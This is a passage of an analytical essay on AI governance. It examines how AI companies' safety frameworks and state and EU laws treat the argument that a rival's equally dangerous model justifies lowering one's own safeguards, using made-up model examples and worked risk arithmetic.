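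The assessor would also need to use a fixed baseline, so that the total risk cannot climb by small steps, and to publish that total. A fixed baseline with combined tests would give B2 a score of ten points, because attackers can do 10% more than they could before any of the four models existed. B2's provider would rightly object that its release changed nothing. The assessor can answer this objection by publishing both the zero increase from releasing B2 and the ten-point total that already existed. A regulator could then allow B2's release and still decide that a ten-point risk calls for action on all four models.

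Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the most demanding because it commits a company to act on a total risk that it only partly controls.

Total risk is very hard to estimate in practice. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little evidence to learn from. Testers can give two models the same test and easily see which scores higher, even if nobody knows how many real attacks a given score corresponds to. A published total risk of "10%", however, could be little more than a guess. A cruder measure might be more useful, such as the share of a fixed set of attack tasks that testers can complete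 using all available models together. This share would rise when the danger rose, and a new release could not reset it to zero, though it would not be a probability of disaster.

An AI company would probably also struggle to produce this figure alone, because it would have to test its rivals' models and learn about their confidential safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to match the industry's current safety standard and share enough information, publicly or privately, for others to know what that standard is. This would help with the missing information but do less to limit risk creep, since a promise to match the current standard allows the standard to fall.

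### How companies have made the decision

OpenAI used comparisons of this kind when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published that month, describes versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI made as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity, since outsiders would be free to try the same. OpenAI concluded that these versions did worse than o3, one of its closed models, which was itself below the level of ability it classes as "High" risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but not substantially. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

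The comparison with o3 is better than a plain post-AI baseline because the "High" level stays the same no matter how dangerous rivals' releases are. The comparison with other open-weight models is the substitution argument in numerical form, and each of the ten companies in the earlier example would have reported a result like "might slightly increase". Both conclusions also compare one model with another, so they don't cover what an attacker could do with gpt-oss and a second model together. In that combination, a model that is weaker overall could still supply a missing piece.

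Tse and colleagues' framework would make such comparisons routine. They write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They would give the most intensive testing and outside audits to open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests to those that match them, and lighter measures to those well below them. This saves effort, but it makes the scrutiny of an open model depend on how capable closed models are at the time. A model that would have needed standard tests in January might qualify for lighter ones a year later, with the same abilities, because the closed models had improved.

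Other parts of the framework partly correct for this. It sets fixed "red lines", outcomes that a developer must treat as unacceptable whatever its rivals do, and directs developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. It also recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A closed model's provider can watch for misuse and block it, while an attacker can strip the safeguards from an open model and share the modified version with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. That is a good reason not to accept "a closed model can already do this" as a complete defence of an open release, although Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that the closed model's safeguards work.

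Tse and colleagues describe a 2026 example, Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Because the model could be put to harmful uses, Z.AI first had selected security partners evaluate it in controlled conditions. It then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. On this account, the case for release rested on testing the model in stages rather than on showing that rivals' models were just as dangerous. Staged testing is particularly useful for assessing combined misuse, because testers can try the new model alongside whatever else is available while the company can still decide not to publish the weights.

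### A substitute that never goes away

Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can undo the release. This makes an open model unusually useful to other providers who make the substitution argument. If P2 is open-weight, anyone who later releases a planning model of similar ability can cite P2 as a substitute for as long as copies exist and attackers can run them. One company's release therefore lowers the post-AI score of every comparable model that follows.

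This benefit does not extend to P2's own provider. P2 was not yet available to anyone when the provider made its decision, so the baseline for judging that decision is a world without P2.

Permanence also affects who can remove the risk in the A-and-B example. Suppose A is open-weight and comes out first. It gets a score of zero because no coding model of the necessary kind exists yet. A year later B comes out and the risk rises to 10%. If both models were closed, either provider could remove the risk by adding a filter or withdrawing its model. But A is already on thousands of computers, so only B's provider can remove the risk. If B's provider publishes its weights too, neither provider can.

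Even a perfectly measured zero on the day of release is therefore the wrong figure for an open model, because the provider should also consider what might become available while people are still using the model. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that something like B will appear and that nobody will keep it from attackers, the expected risk from publishing A is 30% of ten points, or three points. These numbers are made up, and a real provider would find the 30% very hard to estimate. But a provider that enters zero is also making an estimate, which is that no complement will ever appear.

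The same uncertainty applies to the benefits, which defenders of open models would want counted. People who protect computer systems can also keep an open model permanently, adapt it, and combine it with later ones. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. The risk can also fall after release. If software companies repair the flaws that A and B can exploit, the 10% risk might fall to 2%, even with every copy still in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues included a step on future defences for this reason. Once the weights are released, improving those defences is most of what anyone can still do about the risk, and the work falls largely on people who had no say in the release.

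## What do company policies and laws let a provider claim?

Several AI companies have written a form of the substitution argument into their safety rules. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, a document explaining how a company tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do about them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six took rivals' models into account, either explicitly or implicitly.

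| Company and date of framework | What the company compared its model with | What the comparison could change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival's model that had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models of similar ability with weaker security | Security levels |
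| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model passes a danger threshold |

(Amazon did not mention other AI models, but "existing tools" could include them.)

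OpenAI and Anthropic would first decide that a model was dangerous and then ask whether a rival's carelessness justified weaker protections. Anyone who read their frameworks could see that they were making an exception. At Meta and Microsoft, substitutes could affect whether the company judged the model dangerous in the first place. With enough substitutes, the model would never reach the threshold, and the company would have no exception to announce.

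### No critical model among the twelve

Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (a way of causing a catastrophe). A model reached the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would apply this but-for test to one model at a time.

None of the twelve models meets this definition, because each has substitutes. All twelve companies could apply the definition correctly and report that their model was not critical, even though the attacker can choose from 64 working combinations.

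P1 would be critical if it had no substitutes, but would stop being critical once P2 came out, even though the attacker could still do everything he could before.

The wording is harder to apply when it is uncertain whether substitutes would work. On the earlier made-up figures, if P1's substitutes work or fail together, withholding P1 cuts the attack's chance of success from 100% to 41%. That is a large reduction, but a strict reader could still say that the attack might occur without P1. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta would apply the definition in practice.

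All four planning models would be critical under the broader version of the test, which is based on what would happen without any model of this ability. The drawback is that Meta might have to hold back a model even though doing so would prevent nothing.

Meta could still restrict a model below the critical level, since it said it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to release it. But Williams and colleagues point out that other companies compare their models with Meta's, so if Meta released a model with light safeguards, those companies could reduce their own.

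### What the companies say in their defence

OpenAI argued that its safeguards could do less to reduce the risk if a rival released a model carelessly. Anthropic argued that lowering its safeguards would add little danger if another developer had already created a serious danger. The other four companies did not justify their approach in any detail.

Safeguards use computing power. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Filters also turn away some honest users, including people who defend computer systems. If a safeguard prevented no harm, these drawbacks would be a good reason to drop it. A company may also worry about losing customers to a less careful rival, although none of the six gave this as a reason. But a reputation for safety can attract customers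 and staff.

Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning with practice in other industries. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Research on dangerous viruses is a more favorable precedent for AI companies. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may accept that one more adds relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict official oversight, whereas an AI company using one of these clauses would largely be judging its own case.

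### "More protective" than whom?

OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is about marginal risk. Under this part of the framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if it does the following:

1. It rigorously confirms that another developer has a model with High or Critical ability, the framework's two danger levels, and lacks comparable safeguards.
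2. It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI said the promise to stay more protective was meant to avoid a race to the bottom, in which companies keep lowering their safeguards because others have.

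To see how much the promise achieves, suppose that P1 and P2 are the only planning models. P2's safeguards stop 50% of the attackers who ask for a plan, and P1's stop 95%. P1's provider then lowers its figure to 55%, which is still more protective than P2. If every attacker tries both models, the share who end up without a plan changes as follows:

| How the two sets of safeguards are related | P1 stops 95% | P1 stops 55% |
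|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Anyone who gets past P1 can also get past P2 | 50% | 50% |

If the safeguards fail independently, the share of attackers who get a plan rises from 52.5% to 72.5%. P1's provider has then broken the second condition, because it has made the world considerably more dangerous even though it kept its promise to be more protective. If anyone who gets past P1 can also get past P2, the change does no harm. To know which case applies, the provider has to find out which attackers get past each model, as well as how many.

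This also assumes that attackers always switch models. Among those who know only P1, or won't make the effort to try another, the share who get a plan rises from 5% to 45%.

If every company kept the promise, none could lower its safeguards below those of the least careful developer, so two companies could not take turns undercutting each other. But the least careful developer would still set the minimum. If P2's provider cut its figure to 10%, P1's provider could cut its own to 11% without breaking the promise, and any other company with the same clause could follow.

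A fixed minimum would address that problem better. P1's provider could promise to always stop at least 80% of attackers, whatever its rivals did. It would then bear some burdens that a rival avoided, which these clauses are meant to prevent. OpenAI's second condition could partly serve the same purpose, but only if OpenAI interpreted "meaningfully" strictly and knew enough about its rivals to apply the condition.

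### Checking somebody else's safeguards

To use such a clause, a company has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards, and the effect of lowering its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would make these judgements.

It is hard for a company to measure even its own model's abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company knows far less about a rival's model. Public test results may leave out important abilities or come from tests that other companies don't run in the same way. A company that overestimates a rival's model could lower its own safeguards even though attackers have no equivalent model to use instead.

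Safeguards are at least as hard to judge. An outsider can send requests to a rival's model and count the refusals, but this may not reveal what the rival did before release. Two companies can reach a similar level of protection by different methods, so a model that lacks a familiar filter isn't necessarily less protected. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

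Suppose a company checks 100 rival models, of which 10 are both dangerous and poorly protected, and its check is right 90% of the time for both those 10 and the other 90. It correctly flags 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90, so half of the 18 models it has "confirmed" as dangerous and poorly protected are not. The numbers are made up, but they show why OpenAI's word "rigorously" matters. When few rivals fit that description, even a fairly accurate check can be wrong about many of the models it flags.

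The people who do the checking also have an interest in the answer. Williams and colleagues note that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that commercial pressure can make both errors worse. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together on evaluations, but a careless developer has little reason to let a rival examine its model closely.

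The last judgement concerns total risk. OpenAI allowed no "meaningful" increase and Anthropic referred to a "small" one, but neither company defined its term. Without a number, it is hard for outsiders to say that a company has misused the clause. Several small increases can also add up, as with the shifting baselines discussed earlier.

If a rival has not yet released its model, the company has to forecast what the rival will do. Anthropic's 2025 clause covered developers "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. A clause like this can lead to the problem that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes, where each company is reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

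### Anthropic's exception becomes part of the process

Anthropic's position has changed several times. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer posed a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this exception. If Anthropic used it, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

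Anthropic's 2025 policy was still mainly a commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The company replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

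Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the case for George taking the chemical weapons job because someone worse would otherwise do the work. The argument supports continuing development more strongly than it supports removing a filter. A company can keep a filter on P1 and still do research, unless the filter drives away so many customers that the company can no longer compete.

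The new policy also gives marginal risk a regular place in Anthropic's decisions. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that other developers' systems unavoidably pose, it has to explain:

- what it knows about rivals' abilities and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment
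- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The Trust is a separate body that helps govern the company.

These rules make it easier to see when a provider uses the argument, but they may not make the argument harder to use. Anthropic has to describe what it knows about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's 2025 clause required rigorous confirmation. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. That would prevent it from presenting a small marginal risk as proof that its models are safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the Risk Reports assess both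 overall and marginal risk.

Replaceability affects what Anthropic will promise about models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If *all* competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their protection, and to delaying until it can.

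Suppose P1's provider adopted the same two commitments to delay. The first would apply if P1 had no substitutes, and the second would apply if P2, P3 and P4 were all well protected. If P2 and P3 were well protected but P4 was not, neither commitment would require the provider to delay.

Anthropic might still decide to delay, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It also plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do, which is closer to a fixed minimum than OpenAI's promise. Rivals can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them, because it promises a significant effort to match any rival safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost it no more to implement.

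*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions that included aggressive filtering of biological requests and delaying a model called Mythos. His examples show that Anthropic has kept some safeguards at a cost to itself, but they do not restore the commitments, because the company remains free to act differently when the costs rise.

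Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. He was writing about a world in which many companies can build powerful AI. His claim is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the substitution argument, that P1's safeguards stop mattering once P2 exists. It fits more easily with the claim that all the developers' safeguards matter together.

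### OpenAI after August 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the decision followed signs that its Astra model was close to a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes some of the changes in practice. The company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and required stronger evidence during training that a model would behave as intended. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

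OpenAI was measuring that model against its own standards, not a rival's. Holding it back is evidence that competition does not make such restraint impossible. But a decision about one model does not cancel the 2025 clause, which would still let OpenAI adjust the standards themselves if a rival was careless. To prevent that, a replacement for the framework would need to drop the clause or add a fixed minimum.

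In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said it would keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework as well. For biological and chemical weapons, one of the new document's danger levels depends on how much a model helps a beginner compared with the tools available in 2021. P2's release cannot change that result, because P2 did not exist in 2021. In its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic similarly gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

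In the same document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. Its rules for accepting risk refer to danger levels and safety margins, and they make no exception for when a rival is careless. OpenAI also promises to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop holding. The release of a complementary model could be one such condition. For example, if OpenAI released a planning model that was harmless alone, it could record in advance that it would need to reassess the risk if another company released a capable coding model.

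The Preparedness Framework might therefore let OpenAI lower a safeguard because of a rival, while the legal document would still require it to keep the remaining risk acceptable. However, the legal document limits OpenAI only as long as the document keeps those rules, and the company expects to update it.

### Another chatbot is not a public source

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not give victims of an attack a new right to compensation, so a provider would use the substitution argument to show that a risk fell outside the law, not to reduce damages.

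The law's exclusion for publicly accessible information covers a plan that is in a textbook, but not one that is available only from another foundation model. P1's provider therefore can't claim the exclusion by showing that the plan was available from P2, even if P2 is an open-weight model that anyone can download.

The wording leaves a gap if someone asks P2 for the plan and posts the answer on a public website. P1's provider could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model, even though P2 wrote the plan. A court might reject this argument if it thought lawmakers meant to stop AI companies from using one another's outputs as an excuse. The exclusion also covers only *information*, so a provider would find it harder to use if its model had carried out part of an attack itself.

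The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. This exclusion is the part of the law closest to combined misuse. C1 and M1 are software, so P1's provider could claim that P1 caused harm only in combination with them. But the provider would have to show that P1's complete plan did not materially contribute to an attack that needed a plan. The provider of a model that had only corrected the spelling in a message would have a much better case.

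If the provider replies that a contribution is not material when P2 would have made the same one, there are two reasons to doubt that reading. The law's wording concerns what the model contributed, not what another model might have contributed. And where California's lawmakers did address substitutes, they expressly refused to count other foundation models. In *Burrage*, the US Supreme Court also distinguished "contributes to" from "results from". That distinction does not control the meaning of a Californian law, but it makes it harder to read a but-for test into "contribute".

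A provider therefore could not easily argue that P2 puts P1's help outside the law. It might still benefit from P2 through the framework it publishes, because the law leaves developers a good deal of freedom to set their own thresholds and safeguards. A company could include a clause about rivals in its framework, and lowering a safeguard under that clause might then comply with the framework. The company would at least have to make the clause public.

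SB 53 also covers only very large harms. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only certain kinds of incident count. The twelve-model attack costs its victims $10 million, so it falls far below the threshold however the court reads the exclusions.

New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers first passed it in June 2025, took a different approach. It covered harm that a developer had "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and the harm had to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable. Under the last requirement, P1's provider could have argued that no reasonable step of its own would have prevented the attack, because the attacker would have gone to P2. The victim's side could have answered that a filter on P1 would have prevented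 the harm that P1 actually enabled.

Later amendments brought the Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, much closer to California's law. Where courts read the two laws alike, the plea would be weak in New York for the same reasons. Under Illinois SB 315, a provider's chances would depend on the same questions of wording: whether another AI model can count as a public source, and whether the test is what a model contributed or what would have happened without it.

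The European Union comes closest to accepting a rival's model as a reason for a provider to do less. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Commitment 6 of the code covers security, including protection against theft of a model's parameters, but it exempts a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

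This exemption is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing P1 if a better planning model is free to download. But the exemption doesn't apply if the better model is closed and can't be downloaded. It also doesn't help the provider if the attacker used its model through an ordinary account, because better protection against theft would not have stopped him.

Commitment 5 covers safety measures such as filters. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors under this commitment. P1's provider could point out that the EU already accepts the comparison for security. A regulator could reply that the drafters wrote an exemption for security but not for safety, which suggests that they did not intend one for safety. The regulator's reading seems better, but the provider would have an arguable case.

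### A safeguard the company once thought necessary

The asbestos comparison from Williams and colleagues matters most when a company has *lowered* its safeguards. In their example, a worker was exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, and exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. Four of the companies would have had to protect him to prevent the illness, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

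The closest match is an attacker who uses both P1 and P2 for the same piece. Williams and colleagues mention sexual images made without a person's consent as a harm that several models might contribute to.

Suppose P1's provider tested the model, found that it could plan attacks, and added a filter, then weakened the filter a year later because P2 had none. If an attacker then uses P1, the provider can hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable, since it had built the filter to prevent such attacks. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong in this case, but they do not offer a full legal analysis, and the result could vary by jurisdiction.

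OpenAI's conditions would add to the evidence. A company that publicly acknowledges an adjustment puts on record that it knew of the danger and when it lowered its protection. The information it shares about P2 may help its defence by showing that it decided carefully rather than for convenience, but may also show that the company knew attackers could use both models.

P1's provider could still defend itself against a claim of negligence by arguing that a reasonable company does not pay for a filter that prevents nothing, and that it removed this one only after careful checks. This is a better argument than denying that P1 contributed to the harm, because it concerns what the provider knew when it removed the filter. But it works only if the checks were good enough to show that the filter was useless.

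The law could discourage companies from adopting safeguards. If a court treats P1's abandoned filter as proof that its provider foresaw the harm, P2's provider might seem better off for never having built one. A court can reduce this problem by considering what P2's provider knew from its own tests and what proper testing would have shown.
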